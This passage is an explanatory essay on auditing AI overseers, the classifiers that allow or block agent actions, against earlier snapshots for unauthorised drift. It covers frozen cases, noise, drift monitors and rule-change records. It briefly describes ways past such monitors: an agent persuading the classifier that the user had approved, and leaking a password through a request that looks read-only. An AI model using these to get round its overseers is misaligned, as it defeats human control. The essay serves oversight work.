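# Requiring a documented rule change for every verdict shift in audits of AI overseers

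## What the audit compares and what the rule demands

An AI overseer is a model that applies written rules to another system's behaviour and returns a verdict, such as allow or block. Companies use overseers mostly where software acts too fast, or too often, for people to check each step. An audit checks whether an overseer still applies the standard chosen by its operator, the organisation answerable for it. One way to do this is to give the overseer old cases again and compare its verdicts with those of an earlier version. Some verdicts will have changed. Under a strict policy, the auditor requires a documented rule change for each of these, and presumes that any verdict that changed without one is the result of drift, an unauthorised change in the standard the overseer applies.

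Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an overseer of this kind. In its auto mode, a classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's prompt, which by default contains more than twenty block rules, a list of exceptions for harmless actions that match a block rule, and instructions for working out whether the user really asked for the action. The rules are plain prose, and users can add to or replace them, as Anthropic explains in its configuration guide. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a counterpart for its agent Codex that blocks actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations and probing for credentials. OpenAI reports that Codex sessions in this mode stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. People therefore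 see few of the decisions, and a gradual change in the standard could go unnoticed for some time.

### Why an overseer's judgment might change for bad reasons

Part of the worry goes back to Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, and to two posts listed on the Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* and *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*. Dai started from the familiar problem that trained models fail on inputs unlike those they learned from and on inputs built to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their values in a narrow range of circumstances, and outside that range their judgments may be close to arbitrary.

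Even a well-meaning AI system could therefore corrupt the people who guide it. It might give them power faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or produce, at their request, a moral argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. Deliberate manipulation is a further danger, and Dai thought the attacker has an easier job than the defender. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the idea, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how.

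Dai was writing about human overseers, by analogy with the weaknesses of trained models. An AI overseer is itself a trained model with those same weaknesses. One objection in the discussion of the posts was that a person's values cannot be mistaken, because they are the ground truth. Whatever its merits for people, this objection has little force for an AI overseer, because an audit can compare the current model with the operator's written rules and with how an earlier version applied them.

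Some evidence suggests that human standards slip in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers in which a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Nobody had told them to become more lenient, but the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline compares different people at different points, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

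Persuasion is one way something similar could happen to an AI overseer. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what the auto-mode classifier reads, because the agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved. This protects individual verdicts, but a lasting shift requires a change to the overseer itself, such as an edited prompt, an exception that a user adds after too many blocks, or retraining on past approvals. If those approvals came from tired reviewers, the overseer would learn the standard they applied when tired.

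The most common way for verdicts to shift without a rule change may be that the operator replaces the model. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive models review the same conference submissions under the same instructions. The share of papers on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 between two Gemini versions, though no one had asked for a harsher reviewer. Reviewing a paper on a four-point scale differs from deciding whether to block a shell command, and the verdicts of an overseer with explicit block rules might shift less.

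### The comparison

A snapshot is a saved copy of an earlier version of the overseer, consisting of its weights, rules, prompt and settings. Saving only the model's name is not enough, because the auto-mode classifier also reads the project's instruction file and the user's list of trusted services. A user who keeps the default rules also gets any changes Anthropic makes to them between releases.

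The snapshot and the current overseer both judge the frozen cases, a fixed set given to every version of the overseer, so that only the overseer can differ. Live traffic would be unsuitable because the agents under supervision change too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that a judge's error rates can depend on which version of an agent it is judging. Correcting a new agent version's scores with error rates from the old one made comparisons worse on every dataset in that work.

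A verdict shift occurs when the snapshot and the current overseer give different verdicts on the same frozen case, and the difference persists when both are run again. The rerun is meant to screen out run-to-run noise, which occurs when the same overseer gives different verdicts on the same case.

### The rule

A rule-change record is a dated log entry that states what rule changed, why, and which verdicts should change as a result. With that term in place, the rule is short:

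Every verdict shift must have a rule-change record that predates the shift, gives a reason for the change and covers the case. The auditor treats a shift without such a record as presumptive drift, meaning drift until evidence shows otherwise.

A record predates a shift if it is dated before the first version of the overseer that returns the new verdict. An operator who kept only the snapshot and the current version can tell only that the shift happened between the two. A record covers a case if the case fits the record's description of which verdicts should change and the verdict moved in the direction described.

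The rule applies to single verdicts because totals can hide shifts. If ten cases move from block to allow and ten others move from allow to block, the share of blocked actions stays the same even though twenty verdicts changed. Verdicts shifted in both directions when Anthropic hardened the auto-mode classifier after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had attacked it. The changes gave the classifier more context about the environment and explicit rules on handling data. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. By most measures this is an improvement, but the operator would still have to account for the 2% under the rule, and a new rule about what to block does not by itself explain why an attack now gets through.

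### An invented example

Suppose an overseer allows or blocks the actions of software agents, and its operator tests it on 1,000 frozen cases. Since the snapshot, the operator has updated the overseer's model and logged two rule changes. Rule A allows read-only requests to public web pages. Rule B allows an agent to delete files it created in the same session. The overseer, cases and rules are made up but close to real ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that auto mode allows read-only web requests by default. Anthropic's default block rules cover changes to shared resources or jobs that the agent did not create.

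The table shows five of the 1,000 cases, also invented. It takes for granted that both records carry a reason and predate the shifts.

| Frozen case | Snapshot | Current overseer | Record that covers it | Status under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a public documentation page | Block | Allow | Rule A | Explained |
| Agent deletes a temporary file it wrote earlier in the session | Block | Allow | Rule B | Explained |
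| Agent deletes a log file that existed before the session | Block | Allow | None | Presumptive drift |
| Agent submits a form on a public web page | Block | Allow | None | Presumptive drift |
| Agent installs a package that the project already lists | Allow | Block | None | Presumptive drift |

The log file and the web form each resemble something the operator did permit, so a model that applied Rule B a little too broadly might well allow the deletion. The package case shows that stricter verdicts count as well.

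### Unexplained, unauthorised, wrong

In the case of the deleted log file, the auditor has so far found only that the verdict shift is unexplained, meaning that no recorded rule change matches it. Reading the log of rule changes is enough to confirm or refute this.

A shift is unauthorised if nobody with authority over the overseer's standard decided on it. An unexplained shift may still be authorised, for example if a manager approved wider deletion rights in a meeting and forgot to log the decision. An unauthorised shift can also have an explanation on record, if someone documented a pretext instead of the real cause. It must also be clear whose decision counts. According to Anthropic, a developer's personal exception in auto mode can override one of the organisation's ordinary block rules, so the developer may have authorised a verdict that the organisation never would have.

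An auditor has to examine the case itself to tell whether the new verdict is wrong, because the log and the snapshot don't show this. Snapshots can also be wrong. When Anthropic first tested the auto-mode classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier let 17% of them through, and an overseer that never changed a verdict would keep making the same errors. In Guo's main sample, the older Opus version put 82% of the papers on the accept side and the newer one put 12% there, while human reviewers put 31% of their reviews there. The newer version is closer to the human figure. Human reviewers are a rough standard, but it would be hard to argue from these numbers that the unexplained shift made the verdicts worse.

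Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of three open-weight models the same research proposals and the same scoring guide. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor and also better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, with the gap between the two groups growing from 1.88 to 3.17 standard deviations. The newer Mistral model was also more lenient on average, but it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and the gap shrank from 0.73 to 0.24. The written standard had not changed in either case, so the rule would treat both sets of shifts as presumptive drift, even though the Qwen model had become better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones and the Mistral model had become much worse.

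A documented verdict can also be wrong, because the documentation requirement holds an overseer to its operator's recorded decisions, and those decisions can be poor. For example, an agent can leak a password by putting it in the address of a page it requests, and Anthropic's tests of auto mode include such attempts. The request could pass for read-only access to a public page. If the overseer now allows it under Rule A, the shift is explained and presumably authorised, but the verdict is still bad.

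### What researchers have tested

Several parts of the procedure have supporting evidence, and the detection step has been tested most directly, in Li (2026), *Who Drifted*. Li monitored a product whose answers are scored by an AI judge, and regularly had the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items. Because the items and labels never change, only a change in the judge can change the average gap between its scores and the labels. The monitor detected a silent replacement of the judge's model in 60 of 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the monitor correctly attributed the shift to the judge rather than the product in 110 of 120 runs.

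The monitor outputs "judge" in both experiments, but the two changes differ under the rule proposed here. A stricter prompt is a policy change that an operator could have decided on and logged in advance, whereas a silent model replacement involves no decision about the standard. Li's method can detect that the judge has changed. It cannot show whether anyone authorised the change, which Li did not set out to test.

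Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls that sorts a new judge's changes into three kinds: a uniform move up or down, a change in how cases rank against each other, or a collapse in the ability to tell cases apart. They set its thresholds after seeing much of their data, and the audit then gave the matching diagnosis on two later pairs of models. This audit, too, describes the change but does not check who approved it.

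There is less evidence on the documentation. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of written rules for coding agents, tested whether models can find outdated statements in those rules. (It calls these statements drift, a different sense from the one used here.) The best model found 49.6% of the 47 outdated statements in an average run, and twelve were not found in any of the nine runs across three models. False alarms were rare. An operator who relies on one model to check a rule log will probably miss many outdated statements.

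*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a way to avoid much of the problem. In its system for deciding questions under legislation, a model drafts the rules once, and the operator stores them with a record of the model version that wrote them. No language model takes part in the decisions afterwards, so a new model changes nothing until someone rewrites the rules and tests them again. This suits law that can be reduced to logical conditions. It would be harder to apply to auto mode, where many verdicts depend on whether a user's loosely worded request amounts to consent.

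Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure, so there is no measured rate at which presumptive drift turns out to be drift. A test would make some changes to an overseer with proper records and others without, then count how often the procedure correctly presumed drift.

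## Measuring real verdict changes against earlier snapshots

### What to preserve

Storing the old overseer's verdicts takes few resources and makes them simple to compare with the new ones. But each stored verdict comes from a single run, so the auditor cannot tell whether the old overseer would have returned the same verdict again. Stored verdicts also don't cover cases that nobody thought to include at the time. To test repeatability or add new cases, the auditor needs a snapshot that still runs, so the operator has to keep the model's weights.

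Operators who rent a model from a provider do not hold its earlier snapshots. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve hosted models grade the same student essays. Between the Portuguese and English grading, the provider of Claude Sonnet 4 restricted it as a legacy model. Sunkavalli had arranged for every model to regrade twelve fixed essays at intervals, but Sonnet 4 returned no grades for them, and the study has no usable English grades from that model. An operator who lost a model this way before an audit would have only the verdicts already on file.

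A hosted model can also change while keeping its name. The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* argues that results can become unreliable even when researchers don't change their code or prompts. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, adds that editing a prompt template or updating a document store can alter a product's behaviour without visibly changing its code. Dated model versions help, but a provider can still change how it runs them, so Zhang and Yang treated their results on two pairs of hosted models as descriptive only.

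An operator who cannot get the weights can at least run every frozen case several times while the version is available and keep the raw responses. The position paper similarly recommends that published research include a small set of probes, machine-readable details of the model and its settings, and a script that reruns the probes. Rerunning them would reveal that a model had changed, but it would not restore the old version.

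The exact wording of the prompt belongs in the snapshot too. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Mistral model gave nearly every proposal the same score. When Zhang and Yang reworded the scoring guide without changing its meaning, the standard deviation of that model's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53. The same rewording had little effect on the older Mistral model. An auditor who ran the right weights with a reworded prompt could therefore be testing a different overseer from the one that gave the original verdicts.

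The same goes for the code that reads the model's answer. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested models that read a record of an agent's actions and a written policy, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". One model, Gemini 3 Flash, often returned answers that the software could not parse. When the researchers reworded the policy, the share of its verdicts that flipped, beyond ordinary noise, was 7.6% if they ignored these answers and 26.6% if they counted each one as a flip. An overseer's software must handle unreadable answers somehow, presumably by blocking the action, and the snapshot should handle them the same way.

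### Which cases to freeze

Most of the frozen cases should be a random sample of past actions, because only a random sample supports a claim about the overseer's work as a whole. If 1% of all verdicts have shifted, the chance that 300 random cases include none of them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no shifts in 300 random cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so 1,000 cases without a shift would lower it to about 0.3%.

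Even with a bound of 1%, an overseer that judges a million actions a month could have changed its verdict on 10,000 of them. The bound also applies to all actions together, so the rate for a rare kind of action could be much higher. If file deletions make up 1% of the traffic, 300 random cases will include about three, and finding no shift among three cases leaves an upper bound of 63% for deletions.

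The operator should therefore add extra cases for rare but serious actions, and for each rule. If a hundred randomly chosen deletions showed no shift, that would give an upper bound of about 3% on the shift rate for deletions. The auditor has to report these extra cases separately, because a hand-picked set can misstate the overall rate in either direction. Zhang and Yang used 48 hand-picked "anchor" proposals, some sound, some flawed and some ordinary, alongside a larger pool. The anchors overstated the change between two Gemma models: the newer one was stricter than its predecessor by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool. The anchors understated the difference between two versions of GPT, which disagreed about whether a proposal cleared the acceptance score on 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the pool.

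Cases also have to come from the kind of work the overseer reviews. In Zhang and Yang's code review test, the Mistral model that could no longer tell research proposals apart could still separate sound code from buggy code. A public benchmark of agent safety might likewise miss a change that affects one company's deployment scripts.

Keeping the frozen cases private is safer. The proposals came from public conference submissions, and the newer Qwen model could identify 29% of them, compared with 12% for the older one. The change in score between versions was somewhat larger for proposals the models recognised. Zhang and Yang call this difference their weakest finding, since the recognised proposals were also older and better rated. Even so, an audit should not depend on whether a new model has already seen the test cases.

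Frozen cases go out of date as agents gain new tools and users ask for new things, so the operator can add cases each year and keep the old ones. If a snapshot of the old overseer still runs, the auditor can have it judge the new cases too and compare its verdicts with the current overseer's right away. The auditor would have to wait for the next version to make that comparison if only the old verdicts had been stored.

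### Which snapshots to compare

Comparing an overseer with its previous version shows what the latest revision changed, while the people who made it still remember why. But if this is the only comparison, small changes can add up unnoticed. Suppose an operator revises an overseer ten times, each revision changes a different 3% of the verdicts, and the operator investigates only when more than 5% have changed. The operator would approve all ten revisions, even though together they changed 30% of the original verdicts.

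That figure assumes that no two revisions affect the same case. The table shows how much the figure depends on this assumption for an overseer that can only allow or block.

| Which verdicts each of ten revisions moves | Change from the previous version | Change from the oldest version |
|---|---|---|
| A different 3% each time | 3% | 30% |
| A random 3% each time | 3% | About 23% |
| The same 3%, back and forth | 3% | 0% |

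In the second row, some cases move twice and return to where they started. Zhang and Yang tested only single steps between versions, so we can't tell from their data which row real overseers resemble. The last row is a reason to keep the intermediate versions as well, because a case that moves to "allow" and later back to "block" looks unchanged when compared with the oldest snapshot, even though agents may have been able to take that action for months.

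The oldest snapshot should be the version whose verdicts the operator last reviewed and approved as a whole. If the auditor replaces it with the current version after every audit, the comparison with the oldest snapshot becomes another comparison with the previous version, and the auditor never sees the 30% change. An operator may adopt a new standard and measure from there, but someone should make that decision deliberately and write it down.

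Intermediate versions also help show whether a rule-change record predates a shift. If the verdict changed only once, the auditor can find the first version with the new verdict by repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most four tests per case with ten revisions.

### Removing run-to-run noise

Engineers usually try to prevent run-to-run noise by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. This doesn't fully work for safety judges. Weng and colleagues ran each judge three times at temperature zero on the same agent record with the same policy, and counted how often two of the three runs disagreed. The rate was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, had a rate of 6.3%, so greater capability does not seem to eliminate the noise.

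If an auditor ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on 1,000 similar cases and called the two runs "old" and "new", about 63 verdicts would differ although nothing had changed. Under the strict rule, the operator would have to find a documented reason for each. Noise can also make the wrong model look unstable. When Weng and colleagues reworded the policy, GPT-5.4 mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts, depending on the type of rewording. That would have made it look like the least stable of their four main judges. Once they subtracted the 6.8% that changed even without rewording, the average effect of rewordings that kept the meaning was 1.1%, the smallest of the four.

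Subtraction is enough for comparing models, but it gives only a rate. An auditor who has to match individual verdicts to rule changes needs to know which verdicts really shifted. Weng and colleagues also took the majority verdict of the three runs as the model's verdict on each case, which is more useful for this purpose. When they repeated the work with six runs per case, the noise rates moved by at most 0.4 percentage points, so three runs seem to be enough for estimating the overall rate.

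Whether three runs are enough for a single case depends on how close the case is. Suppose an overseer blocks an action nine times out of ten. Two single runs will disagree 18% of the time. The majority of three runs will be "allow" only 2.8% of the time, and two such majorities will disagree about 5% of the time. If the overseer blocks an action half the time, the majority is as random as a single run, and no number of reruns will settle the verdict.

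In the invented example, the snapshot and the current overseer each judge all 1,000 frozen cases once, and their verdicts differ on 106. The auditor then runs both versions three more times on those 106 cases and compares their majority verdicts. The auditor leaves the first run out of the majorities because its results determined which cases were rerun. The majorities agree on 22 cases, so those differences did not persist. The remaining 84 are verdict shifts, including the five cases shown earlier.

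| Step in the invented example | Cases |
|---|---|
| Frozen cases judged by both versions | 1,000 |
| Verdicts that differ on the first run | 106 |
| Differences that do not persist | 22 |
| Verdict shifts | 84 |

If the operator drew the 1,000 cases at random, the shift rate across the overseer's work is probably between 7% and 10%.

Some of the 84 cases may still be noise. If a case's verdict is a coin toss in both versions, it will pass each comparison half the time, so it has a one in four chance of ending up on the list. The auditor can reduce this risk by adding reruns for any case where the three runs gave different verdicts.

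The audit can also miss real shifts. Suppose the snapshot blocks an action 95% of the time and the current overseer allows it 80% of the time. The two will agree by chance on the first run in 23% of audits, and the auditor will never look at the case again. Running both versions three times on every case would catch most of these shifts. It would take 6,000 calls instead of 2,636, a modest cost for most companies if the cases are short.

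The audit report should mention the 22 discarded cases. One of them might be an action that the snapshot always blocked and the current overseer blocks in two runs out of three. The majority verdict is the same, so this does not count as a verdict shift, but an agent that can retry a blocked action would soon get it approved.

### What a new model does to the verdicts

Some model replacements have a much larger effect than noise. Zhang and Yang's study shows this in most detail, because they held nearly everything else constant. They collected 348 machine-learning research proposals derived from conference submissions between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals' soundness and listed their flaws. Zhang and Yang froze the proposals, the instructions and the exact weights of six models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. They registered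 their main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the scores.

They describe a model's score for a proposal as *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*). Here *z* stands for the model's assessments of separate qualities such as soundness and novelty, *w* for how much weight each quality gets, and *b* for a constant that makes the model generally generous or strict. The function *g* turns the result into a score on the scale. The three kinds of change that their audit distinguishes correspond to changes in *b*, *w* and *g*:

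- If only *b* changes, the origin of the scale has moved, and the proposals keep their order.
- If *w* changes, the order changes. Some proposals overtake others, and no adjustment of the old scores can reproduce the new ones.
- If *g* becomes flat, the scale loses resolution. The model may still notice differences between proposals, but it gives them nearly the same score.

Each of the three replacements mainly showed a different one of these changes. The table gives the results in standard deviations and the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed when the new model made the selection.

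| Replacement | Average change on anchors | Average change on wider pool | Main kind of change | Turnover in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | Moved origin | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | Changed order | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | Lost resolution | 59% |

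The newer version of Gemma was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on those they had rated highest. These shifts largely cancelled out, so an auditor who looked only at the average score would have seen little change. Yet this replacement reordered the proposals more than the other two did, once Zhang and Yang allowed for noise.

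Much of the 59% turnover that the study found for Mistral is noise. When Zhang and Yang ran the older Mistral model on the pool a second time, 38% of its own top 30% changed. For the newer version the figure was 2.7%, but this reflects a fixed tie-breaking rule more than consistent judgment, since the two proposals had the same score in 86% of pairs. Zhang and Yang estimate that replacing the model added about 14 percentage points to the average of these two rates, which implies a total turnover of about 34%, well below 59%. With so many tied scores, the result probably depends heavily on how the analysis breaks ties. The corresponding estimated increase was 12 points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

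Zhang and Yang tested whether the gap between versions arose because the new models knew more about the research topics. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap hardly closed, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 0.14 standard deviations. A list of irrelevant facts had at least as much effect as the real one. However, the lists left out most of the flaws that reviewers had found, and information chosen by an expert might have had a larger effect.

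Zhang and Yang studied scores, whereas an overseer usually returns "allow" or "block". If the verdict depends on whether some inner score passes a cutoff, a moved origin would change the verdicts on borderline cases, all in the same direction. A changed order would change verdicts in both directions, including on cases that had looked clear, and lost resolution would give almost every case the same verdict. The direction of the 84 shifts in the invented example, and whether they fall on borderline or clear cases, could therefore give the auditor a first idea of what happened. This extends the model, and nobody seems to have tested it on an overseer.

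### A short audit before the new model goes live

Zhang and Yang developed an audit of about 200 calls from these results. Both versions of the model score a few dozen anchors several times, and the auditor then asks three questions in a fixed order. The first is whether the new version can still distinguish sound anchors from flawed ones. If more than half of its scores are the same number, or its scores for sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, the operator should not deploy it.

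Next, the auditor measures how well the two versions' rankings of the anchors agree and compares this with how well each version agrees with itself on a second run. If the versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself, the operator should rescore everything with the new model or keep the old one. Finally, if the two versions' scores fall on different sides of the acceptance score for more than 10% of the anchors, the operator should adjust the scores to realign them.

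Twenty-four anchors were usually enough when the new model worked normally, as long as they included both sound and flawed proposals. With random sets of eight, the auditor could not compute the first check 62% of the time because one of the two groups was missing. Results close to a threshold need a larger sample. For the two GPT versions, the 12.5% disagreement on the anchors was so near the 10% limit that smaller sets often gave the opposite answer, and only the larger pool resolved the question.

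The procedure needs changes before it can work for an overseer. With only two possible verdicts, the more common one always makes up at least half of the total, so the first threshold would flag almost every model. An operator would have to set a higher threshold based on how often the snapshot blocks, or have the overseer also return a risk score. The overseer may also have no score to adjust.

Adjusting scores would not satisfy the documentation requirement. When Zhang and Yang corrected the older GPT version's scores to match the newer version's, the two versions' disagreement about acceptance fell from 33% to 19% of proposals in the larger pool. Under the strict rule, each remaining disagreement that persisted on a rerun would still need a record.

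### Watching for changes between audits

Full comparisons with the snapshot are occasional, and a hosted model may change the day after one. Li's monitor is meant to detect changes between these comparisons. It does not need the old model, because it compares the current judge's scores with human labels on a fixed set of items, called anchors. The judge rescores one anchor for every five items of ordinary work, and a change in the gap between its scores and the labels means that the judge has changed.

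A second process tracks the product's scores. If that process raises an alarm and the anchors do not, the monitor attributes the drop to the product. If both raise an alarm at around the same time, the monitor attributes it to the judge, because a changed judge makes the product scores unreliable. Li had the monitor wait for a possible anchor alarm, for 300 items in the main setting, before attributing a drop to the product.

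A team that checks for change every few minutes will sooner or later see one by chance. In Li's tests, repeating a standard significance test at each new anchor gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li used a betting test instead. The monitor starts with a notional stake of one and, at each new anchor, places a small bet that the gap has moved in a given direction. As long as the judge stays the same, the bets are fair, and fair bets have at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 100. Li ran ten such series of bets in parallel, one for each direction on each of five scoring criteria, and raised the alarm when any stake reached 100. The chance of a false alarm therefore stays below 10% however long the monitor runs.

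The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, but every run simulated the same event, a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge of an AI assistant's answers, with different random draws. The result shows that the monitor reliably detects this one change under good conditions, with 200 anchors. The typical delay was about 500 items, or 100 anchor checks. When Li repeated the test on summaries of online posts, the monitor detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs. With 50 anchors and less frequent checks, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs in each setting.

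The monitor never attributed this switch to the product, partly because the new judge was more lenient on average and the process tracking the product reacts only to falling scores. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the product's scores. With that prompt, the monitor attributed the drop to the product in 10 of 120 runs on the assistant's answers and in none of 120 on the summaries, where the prompt had a larger effect and the anchors reacted sooner.

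Sunkavalli's results suggest that a simpler check can also work. All five version changes in that study shifted the average grade, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Regrading 20 fixed essays with the old and new versions would have detected four of the five with a probability of at least 86%. Detecting the smallest shift required about 100 essays.

Both methods measure averages, which limits what they can replace. For one of Li's criteria, correctness, the average score fell by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, but the two judges gave identical scores on only 70% of the items. Some of the difference must be run-to-run noise, but the example shows that many individual judgments can change while the average stays stable. Li also points out that the monitor has less power to detect a change confined to one topic, and that the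 human labels become a less reliable reference if people's standard changes. An operator could use such a monitor to decide when to run the full comparison, which lists the shifts case by case.

### What unchanged verdicts can hide

The strict rule requires nothing for the 916 invented cases that are not verdict shifts. Most of them are probably fine, but two overseers can return the same verdict for different reasons, and those reasons may lead to different verdicts on another case. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) examined how closely a model's verdicts and stated reasons correspond. Four models judged whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions, such as keeping to a word limit or sounding motivational. Each model judged each text 90 times at temperature zero and had to give a yes or no with a short justification.

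The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average, but the justifications varied far more. To measure this, Shergadwala grouped justifications that gave the same evidence and calculated the share of the 90 runs in the largest group. For the word limit in the performance reviews, the share was 19%. A model might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and find the text under 200 both times. On matters of style, the share ranged from 35%, for whether a career statement felt action-oriented, to 83%, for whether its headline was a punchy slogan. It was above 90% when the model only had to find specific items in the text, such as named skills.

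The measure is strict. It counts two reasons as different if one gives a word count of 155 and the other 156, or if they cite different but equally good examples of motivational language. The four models, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, are also well behind current ones. Shergadwala ran the same version of each model every time, so the study measures noise in the reasons and does not show how they change when a model changes.

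Zhang and Yang had another model compare the written reasons that the old and new versions of each model gave for their scores. Where a score had moved by at least one point, the two versions had often criticized the proposal differently. Their assessments were essentially the same in only 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. No human checked the comparison, so the percentages are rough. Stated reasons are also not always a good guide to the verdict. The newer Mistral model wrote a specific, sensible critique of each proposal, then gave almost all the proposals the same score.

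The danger is that an audit misses a change in an overseer's reasoning because the verdict happens to stay the same. Suppose the snapshot allowed an agent to delete a temporary file because the session log showed that the agent had created it. The current overseer also allows the deletion, but because the file has "temp" in its name. The verdict on the frozen case is unchanged, so the audit doesn't flag it. The two overseers will disagree only when an agent tries to delete someone else's file with a similar name, and the frozen set may not contain such a case.

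Saving the overseer's stated reasons with each verdict takes little extra work and gives the auditor a chance of noticing this. A more reliable precaution is to freeze cases in pairs that differ only in the fact that should decide the verdict, such as who created the file. Shergadwala advises using ordinary code for whatever code can check, and a language model only for questions that need judgment. A program can usually look up who created a file, and it will give the same answer for the same reason after every change of model.

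## What a rule-change record must contain

The auditor in the invented example has 84 verdict shifts to compare with two rule-change records. The records must be clear enough that someone who did not make the changes can decide, for any frozen case, whether the operator meant its verdict to change.

### The fields

A record begins with the full old and new text of the rule. A summary of the difference isn't enough, because it can leave out a single word, such as "only", that decides a case. If the overseer also reads examples or an explanation of the rule's purpose, the record should include the old and new versions of those too.

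The record must state when someone approved the change and when the first overseer with the new text went into service, so that the auditor can check that the record predates the shift. It must also name the author, who can answer questions about the wording, and the approver, so that the auditor can check whether that person had authority over the standard.

The record should have separate fields for the reason, which is what the operator wanted to achieve, and the evidence, which is what the operator knew at the time. People can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether it justifies the change. A separate evidence field also helps the operator find the rules that relied on evidence that later proves wrong.

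The record then lists which cases the change covers and which it excludes. Exclusions are most useful for actions that resemble the permitted ones. If the overseer later starts to allow an excluded action, nobody can claim that the change was meant to cover it.

Finally, the record lists the frozen cases whose verdicts the operator expects to change and the direction of each change. The operator writes this list before running the new rule.

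The table shows a full record for Rule A beside an inadequate one. Both are invented.

| Field | Full record | Inadequate record |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | "Block web requests unless the user has named the site." | Missing |
| New text | "Allow requests that only read a public web page and send no private data. Block other web requests unless the user has named the site." | Missing |
| Time | Approved 4 May, 10:00; in service from 11 May | "May" |
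| Author and approver | An engineer on the agent team; the head of security | Missing |
| Reason | Agents need documentation to do their work, and users were approving these requests by hand | "Clarified web access policy" |
| Evidence | Review of 200 blocked read requests from April: 194 harmless, 6 with private data in the address | Missing |
| Cases covered | Requests to read a page that anyone can open without logging in | Missing |
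| Cases not covered | Submitting forms; pages that need a login; any address containing a password, key or other private data | Missing |
| Predicted verdict changes | 38 frozen cases, listed by number, from block to allow; none from allow to block | Missing |

With the full record, the auditor can see that the operator meant to allow the public documentation page but not the web form. A record that said only "clarified web access policy" could apply to both. It would also fit a stricter rule, so the auditor would have no grounds to object if the overseer had started blocking documentation pages. The auditor also could not tell who approved the change, or whether a shift that first appeared on 6 May came before or after it.

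Because of the exclusions, the record also doesn't cover the password leaked in a page's address, which a simpler record for Rule A would arguably have covered. If that verdict changed from block to allow, it would be presumptive drift. The operator also has to write the exclusions into the rule itself, because the overseer never reads the log.

### Predicting the verdicts

The prediction has to come first because someone who already knows which verdicts changed can nearly always find a description that fits them.

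To predict the effect of Rule A, its author applies the new text by hand to the frozen cases that involve web requests and lists each verdict that should change. A colleague who did not write the rule can do the same from the text alone. If their lists differ, the text is probably ambiguous, and the operator can fix it before the overseer uses it.

The operator then runs the overseer with the new rule. If a case on the list keeps its old verdict, either the overseer is not following the rule or the author misjudged the case. If the verdict changes on a case that is not on the list but that the record covers, the author overlooked the case, and the shift is explained. If the record does not cover the case, the shift is presumed to be drift.

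Some predictions will be wrong because nobody can foresee every way a model will read a sentence. Nobody seems to have measured how well people predict the effect of a rule on an AI overseer, so an operator would have to use its first few records to learn how many errors are normal. The operator should keep the original list of predictions even if it later corrects the list, because otherwise every prediction will eventually look perfect.

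### How US courts test a change of policy

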